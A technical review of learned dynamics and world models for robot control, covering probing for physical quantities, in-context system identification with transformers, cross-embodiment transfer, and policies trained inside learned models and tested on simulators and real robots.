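If a simple function fitted to a network's internal values can predict a physical quantity on new data, those values contain the quantity in a form that is easy to read out. This does not prove that the network uses the quantity to make its own predictions. Researchers also have to choose in advance which quantity to look for, so a network that represents motion in an unexpected way may appear to have learned nothing.

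Even an untrained network can score highly. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) looked for the energy of a frictionless pendulum inside DreamerV3, a recurrent model that learns from video. Bao used polynomial readouts, which are more flexible than a weighted sum, and in six untrained networks their correlation with the energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. The pendulum's angle and speed determine its energy, so a network that retains both in any form also contains the energy. After training, three networks reached 0.967 to 0.975. The scores of untrained networks are therefore a better baseline than zero, and the R² of 0.9 for force in the Keplerian network is weak evidence that it computes forces.

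A probe also tests whether the state can be decoded at one moment, not whether the model correctly predicts the next state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, planned cart-pole swing-ups with the true simulator but added noise to its predicted steps. The reward fell, but the probes' R² stayed at 1 because the state could still be decoded.

A controller can also earn high reward with an inaccurate dynamics model. In tests by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, TD-MPC2 learned from images and performed well on pendulum and cart-pole tasks, although its predicted internal states soon stopped matching the real ones. When the researchers planned with its dynamics model alone, without the parts that estimate future reward and propose actions, performance dropped sharply.

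A stronger test is to change the quantity inside the network and see whether the prediction changes with it. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, did this early on with small transformers and a mass on a spring:

x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0

Here ω sets the speed of the oscillation and γ the friction. Without friction, the exact update over a time step Δt is

x(t+1) = x(t) cos(ωΔt) + (v(t)/ω) sin(ωΔt)

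v(t+1) = v(t) cos(ωΔt) − ωx(t) sin(ωΔt)

The four coefficients in front of x(t) and v(t) form a matrix. The network does not receive ω or Δt, so it has to infer them from earlier steps before it can compute this matrix.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared this exact method with two approximate ones from numerical mathematics. They tested whether a probe could read out each method's coefficients, whether the coefficients were clearer in more accurate networks, and how much of the hidden vectors the coefficients explained. They also replaced a hidden vector with one reconstructed from the coefficients alone. The exact method did best on every test. After the replacement with its coefficients, 18 of 25 networks still predicted better than guessing. It also did best when they inserted coefficients for a different time step.

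With friction, the evidence was much weaker, as the score for how well the coefficients explained the hidden vectors fell from 0.78 to 0.16. The networks had at most five layers and the data contained no noise, so the result is weak evidence about a 10-million-parameter model of a walking robot. This kind of analysis is also slow because a transformer has no built-in component that corresponds to the physical state (*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, 2025).

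The energy-like quantity stayed nearly constant while the trained DreamerV3 received real video frames, but drifted during rollouts. In a simpler intervention, Bao adjusted the internal state at each step to bring the quantity back towards its starting value, and the error of 50-step video predictions fell by 2.9 to 3.5 percent in all three networks. Similar corrections with random quantities usually made the predictions worse, though for one network 3 of the 20 random corrections helped more than Bao's. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a network can learn a conservation law and still violate it in its own rollouts.

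### Why pushes matter for control

Only gravity acts on the planets in these experiments, so an ellipse that fits their past positions also predicts their future ones. If a spacecraft fires its engine, it moves onto a new orbit. A model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions will then mix the old orbit with the new one until the old positions leave its context window, while a model that calculates motion from forces can add the engine's thrust to gravity.

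A robot receives an action at every time step, so a model that only extrapolates the past trajectory rarely stays accurate for long. NeRD's training data includes random torques, so a network that ignores them has a higher training loss. The orbital results therefore mainly show the risk of training on motion without known forces.

Gu and Yan (2026), in *FoLaSim*, make this precise. They write the motion of a robot or mechanism as

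M s̈ + C ṡ + ∇V + d = B u

where s is its posture, M its inertia, C the effect of its own motion, V the potential energy, d the friction and u the effort of the motors. Multiplying M, C, V and d by the same factor changes nothing when u is zero. A cart-pole with twice the mass in both cart and pole, for instance, falls exactly as the original does. But a 10-newton push on the upright system accelerates the original 1 kg cart at 10 m/s² and the heavier one at only 5 m/s². A network could predict all unpushed motion perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of two about every push.

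Good control also makes the law of motion harder to learn from recorded motion. A stiff controller keeps an arm on its commanded path, so the recorded motion looks the same with or without a load. Gu and Yan show that the information about the dynamics in the motion falls with the square of the controller's stiffness, while the information in the motor effort levels off at a fixed value. On a real arm, they found that a payload showed up in the motor effort but not in the motion. Recordings of a well-controlled robot that leave out motor torques may therefore teach a model very little about how the robot responds to force.

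The training data also determine whether a model adjusts when conditions change. Gu and Yan trained a small model on simulations of one arm with many different dynamics. It inferred the current dynamics from recent motion and effort, and predicted with a mean error below 0.06 degrees. A model trained on a single set of dynamics did not use recent motion and effort in this way. Without further training, the model trained on varied dynamics predicted a real arm's motion, and the commands it selected reduced the measured cost by 23 percent across three reaching tasks.

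When the training data do contain varied pushes, ordinary prediction training can teach a model fairly subtle physics. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six video generators on simulated lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They trained the models only to produce the correct video, without using equations of motion. They count a law as learned if the predicted motion obeys it in new cases, regardless of how the network makes the prediction. This is a sensible standard for a controller, which uses only the predictions.

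One of the laws was that wide swings take longer than narrow ones. For a pendulum with natural period T₀ released at an angle θ₀, the period is approximately

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

with the angle in radians, and the exact formula makes a swing from 60 degrees 7.1 percent slower than one from 10 degrees. This effect accounted for only 0.74 percent of the squared movement in the training videos. Five of the six models still reproduced it when they received two seconds of earlier motion. Li and colleagues also changed the shaking halfway through some tests, halving it, stopping it or switching it to a different one. The most accurate model, Wan, followed 60 of 63 such changes closely, and the least accurate followed 27.

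Some weaknesses did not show up in the average error in the lamp's position. Given a single image of a lamp held at 60 degrees, Hunyuan, the second most accurate model, left the lamp motionless in mid-air. Given two seconds of true motion ending in the same pose, it swung the lamp correctly and with the right change in period. The model could reproduce the law but failed to predict from one image that the lamp would fall. A controller that started from a single camera frame would face this error at its first prediction.

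## How well do the models predict robots and conditions they were not trained on?

A robot in use soon encounters conditions missing from its training data, such as a faster turn, a heavier load or a worn gear. Engineers would also like to reuse a model on a new robot instead of collecting data again, but NeRD and FlashNeRD do not allow this because each network models a single robot.

### New states, changed physics and new robots

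The one-step map s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) can fail to match the training data in three ways.

A robot may reach new states or receive unfamiliar commands while its dynamics f stay the same. This happened in NeRD when the Ant robot spun fast, and the model overestimated the reward by 17 percent. What the model learned from other motions still holds, so training it on recordings of the missing motion would correct the error.

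When the physics changes, f itself changes. Suppose an arm joint has an inertia of 0.5 kg·m², so a torque of 5 N·m accelerates it at 10 rad/s². If a load raises the inertia to 0.6 kg·m², the same torque gives 8.3 rad/s². The old model is now wrong even in states that its training data covered densely, and more recordings of the unloaded arm would not help. The model has to infer the load from recent motion before it can predict well. The load is also likely to pull the arm into states missing from the training data, so the earlier problem remains.

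The inputs and outputs of f change with a new robot. The Franka arm has seven motors and ANYmal has twelve, so a network built for seven torques cannot take twelve. Even if two robots have the same number of motors, the fourth number may describe a knee on one and an elbow on the other. The model must work out what each number means as well as the robot's masses, lengths and friction.

This order doesn't always hold. For example, the effect of a few extra grams of payload is easier to predict than a walking robot's first fall onto its back.

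### What recordings from one regime leave open

A hanging pendulum that swings without friction follows

θ″ = −(g/l) sin θ

Someone who records only swings of up to 5 degrees could fit a simpler law just as well:

θ″ = −(g/l) θ

Gravity accelerates a pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle from hanging straight down. A simpler law uses the angle itself. Within 5 degrees the two accelerations differ by at most 0.13 percent, which sensor noise easily hides. At 60 degrees the simpler law gives an acceleration 21 percent too large. When the pendulum points straight up, the true acceleration is zero, but the simpler law predicts its largest acceleration.

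If any function f fits the recordings, adding a function h that is zero at every recorded state gives a function with exactly the same training error. The data therefore cannot favour f over f + h, and a network's predictions outside the recorded region depend on its architecture and training, not on evidence. For example, recordings of a legged robot walking include no contact between its back and the floor, so they contain no information about how it rocks when lying on its back.

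Further assumptions can close the gap. If the engineer knows that the law contains sin θ, small swings are enough to determine g/l, and the equation then covers every angle. Data from related systems can play a similar role. A network trained on thousands of other pendulums swinging all the way round needs only a few small swings of a new one to estimate its g/l. However, the data still don't determine how systems outside the training family behave, just as small swings alone didn't determine the motion at large angles.

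### In-context system identification

In engineering, system identification means building a model of a system from its recorded inputs and outputs. For example, suppose a system follows the rule x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), with unknown a and b. If it starts at zero, moves to 0.5 after an input of 1, and then falls to 0.45 with no input, b must be 0.5 and a must be 0.9. Engineers normally run a larger fitting procedure of this kind for each new system.

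Forgione, Pura and Piga (2023), in *From system models to class models*, trained a transformer to do the job in a single pass. The network reads a short record of a system it has never seen, called the context, together with a list of future inputs, and outputs the system's response. Its weights do not change. During training, every example comes from a new, randomly generated system:

loss = average over systems of ‖y(m+1…N) − M(u(1…m), y(1…m), u(m+1…N))‖²

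Here u is the inputs, y the outputs, m the context length and M the transformer. Memorising any one system does not reduce this loss much, because the next example comes from a different system. The network has to learn to infer a system's behaviour from its context.

In these tests, the transformer's encoder read 400 steps of context, and its decoder produced the next 100 outputs. The decoder received only the future inputs, never its own predictions, which avoids compounding error. Each system had one input and one output. Some were linear, with up to ten internal variables. Others were Wiener–Hammerstein systems, in which a signal passes through a linear stage, a nonlinear distortion and another linear stage.

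With outputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the transformer's error was 0.013 on linear systems and 0.112 on nonlinear ones. Conventional fitting on the same 400 steps reached 0.007 and 0.072, although Forgione and colleagues gave it the exact structure of the nonlinear systems. The transformer simulated all 256 nonlinear test systems in two seconds, while fitting took about a minute for each. The transformer was trained on data without noise, and when the context had a noise level of 0.5, its error on nonlinear systems rose to 0.703, compared with 0.378 for fitting.

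The error of a separate one-step predictor became very small after about 20 steps of context on linear systems and settled after about 200 on nonlinear ones.

Forgione and colleagues also tested linear systems outside the training range. The slowest systems in training lost 3 percent of a disturbance per step, so they took 23 steps to lose half of it. In the wider test range, some systems lost only 1 percent per step and took 69 steps, and others oscillated faster than any in training. The average error rose from about 0.01 to 0.066.

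Rufolo, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for System Identification*, later trained a similar transformer only on simulated Wiener–Hammerstein systems and tested it on three standard sets of real measurements. One set came from two cascaded water tanks that can overflow, a system structured differently from those used in training. The transformer's error was 0.429, compared with 0.452 for an LSTM and 0.421 for the best specialised network, both trained on the tanks' own data. The transformer made its predictions in 0.22 seconds, while the LSTM needed between one and 24 hours of training. The tanks suit this method because their training set is very small and a dedicated model easily overfits it. Rufolo and colleagues expect well-tuned conventional methods to do better when data are plentiful.

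### Unfamiliar commands

The same transformer, trained on inputs that were smooth sums of sine waves, failed on a simulated chemical reactor whose coolant flow switched randomly between two values. Its error was 1.249, while always guessing the average output would give an error of about 1.

Two rounds of further training separated the causes of the failure. When Rufolo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on switching inputs but kept the original family of systems, the error fell to 0.242. When they fine-tuned it on 800 simulated reactors with switching inputs, the error fell to 0.115, close to the noise level of 0.1. A network trained from scratch on the same 800 reactors reached 0.136. Most of the failure therefore came from the unfamiliar input signal, and much less from the unfamiliar physics. For a robot, this suggests the simple precaution of fine-tuning the model on the kind of commands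 the controller will send, which engineers usually know in advance even though they rarely know the exact dynamics.

Bianchi Bazzi, Shahid and colleagues (2024) had earlier met the same difficulty in *RoboMorph*, which applied the method of Forgione and colleagues to a simulated Franka robot arm. They varied the masses of the links, their centres of mass, the joint stiffness and damping, and the starting posture. The transformer received the torques for all 1,000 steps (16.7 seconds) and the true motion for the first 20 percent, then predicted the joint angles and the position and orientation of the hand for the rest.

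The model was trained on torques made of sine waves and on chirps, which are waves whose frequency changes over time. Modest frequency changes did little harm to its predictions, and signal frequency mattered more than the randomised masses. The model was then tested on arms that traced spirals under a feedback controller. The table gives R² for a few of the predicted quantities, where a negative value means the prediction was worse than guessing the average.

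| Quantity | No further training | Fine-tuned on spirals, 2.5 hours | Trained on spirals from scratch, 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, x position | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| Hand, height | −3.01 | 0.87 | −1.25 |
| First joint | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| Fourth joint | −0.67 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

R² can be low even when errors are small if the measured quantity barely moves, so the negative values partly reflect small motions. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the improvement did not carry over to other tasks. The model fine-tuned on spirals performed poorly on circles. Bianchi Bazzi and colleagues concluded that a black-box model of one arm that works for every type of control action "appears structurally unfeasible".

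*Diffusion Sequence Models for Generative In-Context Meta-Learning of Robot Dynamics* (Moroncelli, Rufolo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether diffusion models handle unfamiliar conditions better than RoboMorph, its baseline. The study again simulated Franka arms with random parameters, this time with 320 steps of context and 80 steps to predict. Each model trained on 3.5 million trajectories. The four training sets covered progressively wider ranges of torque frequency. For sums of sine waves, the narrowest set had a single base frequency of 0.15 Hz, and the widest ranged from 0.01 to 0.30 Hz. The tests included faster signals, such as 0.45 Hz, so they measured how well the models predicted unfamiliar commands and motion rather than unfamiliar arms.

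Inside the training range and at low frequencies, RoboMorph was about as accurate as the diffusion models. Above the range, its accuracy fell sharply, much more than theirs did. Most of the difficult signals could be predicted to within 3.5 degrees per joint. Wider training data improved RoboMorph considerably, and the diffusion models needed it less.

Moroncelli and colleagues attribute the diffusion models' advantage to learning a distribution of possible trajectories, while RoboMorph learns a single best guess. One of their diffusion models is a transformer with the same number of layers and vector size as RoboMorph, and it was also more robust than RoboMorph. That makes the training method a likelier cause than the type of network, though the two transformers also differ in how they receive the torques.

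The diffusion models were much slower than RoboMorph. Each prediction needed 100 passes through the network and took about a hundred times as long. To save time, Moroncelli and colleagues started from the previous prediction instead of pure noise and ran only the last five passes, which took about 40 milliseconds. The diffusion transformer lost little accuracy with this change, but the convolutional models lost much of theirs, including the one that had been best with all 100 passes. The transformer remained more accurate than RoboMorph outside the training range and became slightly less accurate inside it. Even 40 milliseconds is twice the control interval of a walking robot such as ANYmal. None of these models has yet controlled a real arm.

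### A transformer for real cars

*AnyCar to Anywhere* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested a transformer on small physical cars. This one model was trained on about 100 million steps of simulated driving, with cars of many sizes on many surfaces in four simulators. The state is the car's position, heading and velocities, and the action is its throttle and steering. Like the model of Forgione and colleagues, the transformer reads a history and a list of future actions and predicts all the future states at once.

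To prepare the model for bad measurements, the researchers corrupted the histories during training by adding noise, hiding random parts, and replacing some values with extremely large or small ones. They then fine-tuned the model on ten minutes of real driving, holding its weights close to the original so that it would keep what it had learned from the simulated cars. After fine-tuning, the model trained with all three kinds of corruption predicted real trajectories best.

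The controller, a form of MPC, compared 600 candidate action sequences every 20 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. The cars had to follow a racing line. The table gives the tracking error, a weighted sum of errors in position and speed. The comparison model is a conventional bicycle model, which treats each left-right pair of wheels as a single wheel and has parameters fitted to data. The last column gives results for a simple steering rule that uses no dynamics model.

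| Car and change | AnyCar | AnyCar without real data | Bicycle model | Steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 scale, towing a box | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 1/10 scale, extra load | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 1/10 scale, four plastic wheels | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 1/10 scale, two plastic wheels | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 1/10 scale, plastic wheels and box | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
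| 1/16 scale, plastic wheels | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Of the test conditions, only the towed box and the extra load on ordinary wheels appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model also did well with the plastic wheels, and on a smaller car whose data was not used in this round of fine-tuning. Without real data, the transformer did worse than the simple steering rule in two of the six tests, so variety in simulation did not fully prepare it for a real car.

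Lower prediction error did not always lead to better tracking. When the car towed a box, the bicycle model had about half of AnyCar's prediction error (0.14 against 0.27) but tracked the line less accurately.

The largest gains came when the smaller car had to estimate its own position from a laser scanner. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned AnyCar on slow driving with these imperfect estimates. At high speed, the fine-tuned model's tracking error was 0.57, compared with 1.26 for the bicycle model and 1.30 for AnyCar without fine-tuning. Part of this advantage comes from learning the sensors' errors rather than the car's physics.

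*One Model to Drift Them All* later extended the idea to drifting on two real cars. According to *MVAdapt* (2026), the drifting model must adapt while driving to transfer accurately to new vehicles.

### Robots with different bodies

All the cars above share one list of states and actions. To handle robots with different numbers of joints, *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (Schubert, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives each number its own token. For a robot with three sensor readings and two motors, each time step has three sensor tokens, two motor tokens and one reward token, followed by a separator before the next step. One network can therefore process the history of any robot. It predicts the next state one token at a time, as a language model generates text.

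In a DeepMind study, Schubert and colleagues tested a transformer dynamics model with a deliberately simple MPC planner that drew its candidate action sequences at random. In one experiment, they pretrained a 77-million-parameter transformer on 80 simulated environments, none of them similar to a cart-pole, and then fine-tuned it on cart-pole data. The model did not transfer at all without fine-tuning, but when fine-tuned it needed only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the data that the same network needed from scratch. A small feedforward network still did better with only ten episodes of data, but the pretrained transformer did better with 100 to 1,000. Adding carts with two and three poles to the pretraining data improved the result further, which fits the idea that transfer depends on having similar systems in the training set.

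Schubert and colleagues needed much denser coverage of possible bodies to get transfer without fine-tuning. They generated up to 10,000 random simulated bodies with 4 to 20 joints and trained on expert motion from each. Planning with their largest model, which had 362 million parameters, earned about half of the best possible reward on ten bodies that were not in the training data.

The same network could also serve as a policy, because the expert data included the actions. As a policy, it showed no significant transfer to the new bodies, even though the researchers first gave it a stretch of optimal behaviour, which the planner did not get. A policy trained on a single body reached about 80 percent of the optimal score, so neither the network's size nor the data quality explains the failure. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the best behaviour changes more abruptly from body to body than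 the physics does. Some bodies move best by crawling like a centipede and others by rolling, though all follow the same physical laws. The researchers also suspect that random candidate actions make a planner less likely to get stuck on a wrong prediction.

The approach was slow. The 77-million-parameter model produced about 500 tokens per second on one processor core, so predicting one step of one candidate sequence for a simulated humanoid with 67 sensor readings would take 0.13 seconds. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that transfer also vanished when the target was complex and there were few training bodies, as with a simulated walker.

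Yin and colleagues had more success with a transformer that still uses one token per number but arranges the tokens in a grid of time steps and quantities. It applies attention over time for each quantity, then across the quantities at each time step. They trained it on 1.3 million trajectories from 80 environments, then fine-tuned it on three unfamiliar simulated robots, including a walker. For 12 of 15 training datasets, the pretrained version had a lower average error than one trained from scratch. Pretraining made a set of feedforward networks worse, so a broad dataset does not guarantee transfer.

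In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Yin and colleagues tested how much the context helps. They trained the model on simulated pendulums under varying gravity and tested it on held-out values of gravity. Access to the past reduced the model's squared error to about a sixth on the pendulums and about a third on walkers with unfamiliar friction and mass. The model cannot predict values of a quantity outside the range in its training data, because the bins for each quantity span only that range.

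An engineer often knows a new robot's physical design in advance and can give it to the model directly. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) does this for four-legged robots, with a recurrent network instead of a transformer. At every step, the network receives a short vector, taken from the robot's design file, that describes its leg lengths, hip spacing, weight distribution and motor strength. A policy trains entirely inside the model.

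The researchers trained on seven robots and tested on an eighth, with all weights frozen. For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy in the simulator and gave it the same description of each body. The table gives the average reward. The Unitree B2 is the hardest case because no training robot has the same combination of weight, stance and motor strength.

| Method | ANYmal-D | Unitree Go1 | Unitree B2 |
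|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained through the learned model | 18.2 | 35.5 | 12.1 |
| Policy with the same body description | 10.1 | 23.1 | −0.2 |
| Policy trained on the test robot itself | 21.8 | 39.7 | 13.6 |

On real hardware, the transferred policy controlled ANYmal-D and Go1 in ten one-minute trials each without a fall. Its errors in following the commanded velocity were about 7 to 13 percent larger than those of policies trained for each robot.

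These results agree with Schubert and colleagues' finding that dynamics transfer better than behaviour, but the comparison is less direct because the policy had to transfer too. It was frozen and acted on the model's internal state, with no new planning for the new robot. That internal state also seems to correct mistakes. When the researchers made the body description wrong by 20 percent, the transferred policy's episodes kept about 80 percent of their length, while the ordinary policy's fell to about a third. With a payload or weakened motors, which the description did not mention, the transferred policy's episodes kept 75 to 84 percent of their length.

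In the same study, three learned models, including a transformer, had to infer the body from recent motion, and none produced a usable policy for the mixed group of robots. This is weak evidence against in-context identification, because those models also lacked the method's rescaling of rewards between robots, and the new model failed too whenever the researchers removed the rescaling. All the robots had three-segment legs and twelve motors, and walked on flat ground.

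Two studies from late 2026 avoid part of the problem by separating what depends on the robot's body from what doesn't. *Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics* (2026) combines a shared model of how the camera's view changes with a small dynamics model for each robot. After training on seven simulated robots, the system needed three minutes of driving data to identify the dynamics of an unfamiliar real robot with skid steering. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) replaces joint commands with learned motion codes and predicts how a scene changes when a hand manipulates it. On three robot hands absent from training, its errors were broadly similar to those for the same hand, and well below the 49.5 mm error from assuming that nothing moves. Both systems still need a way to turn motor commands into motion for each new body. The first measures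 the new robot's dynamics, and the second uses a separate mapping of movements between hands.

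## Do controllers trained inside a learned model work outside it?

A learned dynamics model can predict recorded motion well and still be poorly suited to training a controller. The decisive test is to freeze the model's weights, train a policy entirely on its predictions, and run that policy unchanged on the modeled system.

The reward a policy earns inside the model can't replace a test outside it. For example, if a cart-pole model wrongly predicts that shaking the cart from side to side keeps the pole upright, a policy that learns to shake the cart would earn full reward in the model but drop the pole outside it. NeRD's predictions had a milder error of this kind for the fast-spinning Ant.

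The result also depends on where the researchers test the controller. They tested the policies trained in NeRD and FlashNeRD in a simulator, except for one policy they ran on a real Franka arm that touched nothing. Tests in a simulator can't show whether the simulator matches the real world.

### Robotic World Model

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies inside a neural network that predicts a robot's next state, then ran them on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. The network is a GRU with two layers of 256 units, not a transformer. For ANYmal D, its input at each time step is 45 numbers describing the robot's state (the body's velocity and rotation rate, the direction of gravity, and the angle, velocity and torque of each of the twelve joints), plus the policy's twelve target joint positions. The G1 has 29 joints,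 so its state takes 96 numbers. The network also predicts which parts of the robot touch the ground and whether the robot has fallen.

In training, the GRU reads 32 recorded steps (0.64 seconds) and then predicts eight more, feeding each prediction back in as input. Li and colleagues compared it with a feedforward network, the recurrent network used in Dreamer and a small two-layer transformer. The GRU had the lowest rollout error on every task, from arm movements to humanoid walking.

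This comparison mixes the effect of network type with that of training method, because the three alternatives trained with teacher forcing. The GRU also did much worse with teacher forcing, and Dreamer's network did about as well as the GRU after training on its own predictions. The transformer could not be trained that way because training it over several steps ran into the limits of GPU memory. To make eight predictions from a 32-step window, it processes 8 × 32 = 256 steps and must store the intermediate results for all of them during training, while the GRU updates its memory only about 40 times.

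Policy training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on a single simulated robot and record the motion.
2. Update the network on these recordings.
3. Start 4,096 imagined robots from recorded states and let the policy control them inside the network for 100 steps, or two seconds.
4. Improve the policy with PPO.

This is a weaker version of the test because step 2 updates the network during training. Early on, the policy earned more reward in the network than in the simulator because it exploited the network's small errors. Updating the network on new recordings gradually closed this gap. The simulated robot failed more than 20 times on average during training, so the team did not run this phase on a real robot.

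The policies then ran on both real robots without further training. They followed velocity commands and kept the robots balanced when something struck them. The table compares the method with PPO trained directly in a detailed simulator.

| | Robotic World Model | PPO in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated steps used | 6 million | 250 million |
| Training time | 50 min for the network, 5 min for the policy | 10 min |
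| Tracking reward on hardware | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

The learned model needed about a fortieth of the data but took more than five times as long, so it makes sense mainly where simulation is slow or inaccurate. Despite the equal rewards, Li and colleagues write that their method still falls short of well-tuned reinforcement learning in a good simulator. They also tried DreamerV3 and SHAC, two other ways of training a policy in a learned model, but neither produced a policy they could run on the robots. SHAC relies on the model's derivatives, which tend to be misleading around contact.

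The same team (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) came closer to the strict test in a follow-up, *Offline Robotic World Model*. They trained a similar network on a fixed set of recordings and left it unchanged while the policy learned. The resulting policy walked on a real robot, but without a well-chosen penalty on uncertain predictions, policies scored well in the model and failed outside it.

### Deciding what the model has to learn

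In *Learning the Right Abstraction* (August 2026), Zhang and Negrut froze a causal transformer, trained a controller inside it, and then transferred the controller out of it. They worked with Project Chrono, a simulator that can model soft soil as millions of particles. Chrono simulates a Humvee (a four-wheeled military vehicle) on such soil at about a seventh of real time, which is far too slow for reinforcement learning.

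Their approach, neural reduced dynamics, leaves most of the simulator's state out of the network. It sorts the available quantities into four groups. The first contains the state variables that affect how the system moves next, and the network predicts only these. The second contains the actions, which come from the controller. The third is a context label, which identifies the operating conditions when the same state and action would otherwise have two different outcomes. The fourth contains everything that ordinary equations can recover from the predicted state. The table shows how this worked for three tasks.

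| | Humvee following a path | Tracked vehicle driving to a goal | Arm reaching a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagated state | 15 numbers: forward and sideways velocity, roll, pitch, three rotation rates, and the load and speed of each wheel | 3 numbers: forward and sideways velocity, turning rate | 8 numbers: four joint angles and their velocities |
| Action | Steering, throttle, brake | Steering, throttle, brake | Four target joint angles |
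| Context | Rigid ground or soft soil | None | None |
| Recovered by equations | Position and heading | Position and heading | Position of the hand, distance to obstacles |

A vehicle's position and heading do not affect how it responds on level ground, so the program recovers them from the predicted velocities v₁ (forward) and v₂ (sideways) and the turning rate r:

x(t+1) = x(t) + (v₁ cos ψ − v₂ sin ψ) Δt

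y(t+1) = y(t) + (v₁ sin ψ + v₂ cos ψ) Δt

ψ(t+1) = ψ(t) + r Δt

The network needs the arm's joint angles as input, even though they could be calculated by adding up velocities, because gravity pulls differently on a raised arm than on a lowered one. When Zhang and Negrut gave it only joint velocities, the drift in the hand's position after two seconds rose from 1.2 to 30 percent of the distance moved.

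The Humvee's state includes wheel speeds and loads because its wheels slip. A wheel with a radius of 0.5 metres that turns at 10 radians per second would move the vehicle at 5 m/s if it gripped perfectly. If the vehicle moves at only 4 m/s, the slip is (5 − 4)/4, or 25 percent, which is typical of the soft soil in this study. A model needs both speeds to represent slip. Removing the wheel speeds and loads from the state raised the error of ten-second rollouts on soil from 5.4 to 8.0 percent of the distance driven. On rigid ground, where wheels barely slip, removing them did not increase the error.

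Removing the context label raised rollout error on rigid ground from 3.7 to 8.3 percent but barely changed the error on soil. The network's input included up to 128 past steps (1.28 seconds), which should contain enough evidence of slip to tell the two surfaces apart, but the network did not use that evidence reliably over long rollouts. An engineer who knows the operating conditions does better to supply them than to rely on the network to infer them from past steps.

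### Choosing a model by its rollouts

Zhang and Negrut trained their networks with teacher forcing because they consider derivatives through long chains of predictions too noisy. To make up for this, they saved the network regularly during training and kept the version with the lowest rollout error on held-out recordings, rather than the one with the lowest one-step loss.

Models with nearly the same one-step loss can have very different rollout errors. A six-layer and an eight-layer version of the Humvee model had one-step losses of 0.0022 and 0.0025 on rigid ground, and 0.095 and 0.094 on soil. In ten-second rollouts on rigid ground, the six-layer version was off by 9.1 percent of the distance driven and the eight-layer version by 3.7 percent. Removing the terrain label more than doubled the rollout error but barely changed the one-step loss.

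Part of the reason is that the loads on wheels in loose soil jump almost randomly from step to step, so much of the one-step loss on soil comes from variation that no network could predict.

One-step loss also doesn't measure whether errors cancel over time. Suppose a model's predicted change in speed is off by 0.0001 m/s at each of 1,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, and nothing in the dynamics corrects the errors. The one-step squared error is the same whatever the signs of the errors, but the final predicted position is off by half a metre if they all have the same sign and typically by about 2 cm if their signs are random.

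Rollout error is a better guide than one-step loss, but an imperfect one. A model trained only on soil had lower rollout error on soil than the model trained on both surfaces (4.2 against 5.4 percent), yet the policy trained inside it followed paths on soil less accurately. The researchers did not report results for policies trained in the model versions that one-step loss would have picked, so their study does not show how much choosing by rollout error improved control.

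### Back in the simulator

To train the Humvee's policy, Zhang and Negrut ran 2,048 copies of the frozen transformer on one GPU. They gave the transformer only the last 16 steps instead of 128, which made training almost seven times as fast without making the policy less accurate. The policy received no terrain label, so it could respond to the terrain only through the wheel speeds and loads.

The researchers then tested the policy back in Chrono, on 20 new paths for each kind of terrain. Neither the model nor the policy had been trained on the bumpy ground, where heights varied by up to 0.6 metres either way. The table gives the median distance from the intended path for this policy and two others trained in models of a single surface.

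| Terrain | Trained on both surfaces | Rigid ground only | Soft soil only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, rigid | 0.157 m | 0.174 m | 0.232 m |
| Soft soil | 0.180 m | 0.854 m | 0.231 m |
| Bumpy, rigid (unseen) | 0.149 m | 0.187 m | 0.213 m |

All 180 runs reached the end. The policy trained on both surfaces did best everywhere, but on rigid terrain its lead over the rigid-ground policy is small compared with the spread between paths. On the bumpy ground, the two averaged 0.229 and 0.238 metres. The rigid-ground policy's failure on soil is much clearer. There is no policy trained directly in Chrono for comparison, so the results don't show how close these policies come to the best possible performance.

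The tracked vehicle is harder for such a small model to capture, because Chrono simulates 154 moving parts and the network predicts how only three numbers change. In Chrono, the policy reached 100 of 100 goals placed 20 to 40 metres away. A goal counted as reached within 0.75 metres, the same distance at which training gave the policy its bonus. The policy typically got no closer than 0.69 metres, so it would do much worse under a slightly stricter limit.

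The arm reached 97 of 100 targets to within 5 cm, with a median error of 4.2 cm. All three misses were low targets, in a region with little training data. The arm never hit anything because a separate geometric check rejected every command that would have brought it into contact with the ground, the vehicle or itself. The network could not have learned to avoid collisions from its training data, which contained none.

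### What the 58,400-fold speed-up compares

Zhang and Negrut measured the tracked-vehicle model running 58,400 times as fast as Chrono, but they compared 2,048 copies of the network on a GPU with one Chrono process on an ordinary processor. Together, the copies simulate 16,300 seconds of motion per second, while Chrono simulates 0.279. Each copy simulates about 8 seconds of motion per second, or 29 times Chrono's speed. Chrono also simulates the whole vehicle with its arm, while the network predicts only how the vehicle's body moves.

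The ratio depends heavily on how slow the original simulation is. It was 11,500 for the Humvee on soft soil and 239 on flat, rigid ground, where a single Chrono process runs seven times faster than real time. These figures exclude the time needed to generate the training data, which for the Humvee would be about nine days on a single process at the measured speeds.

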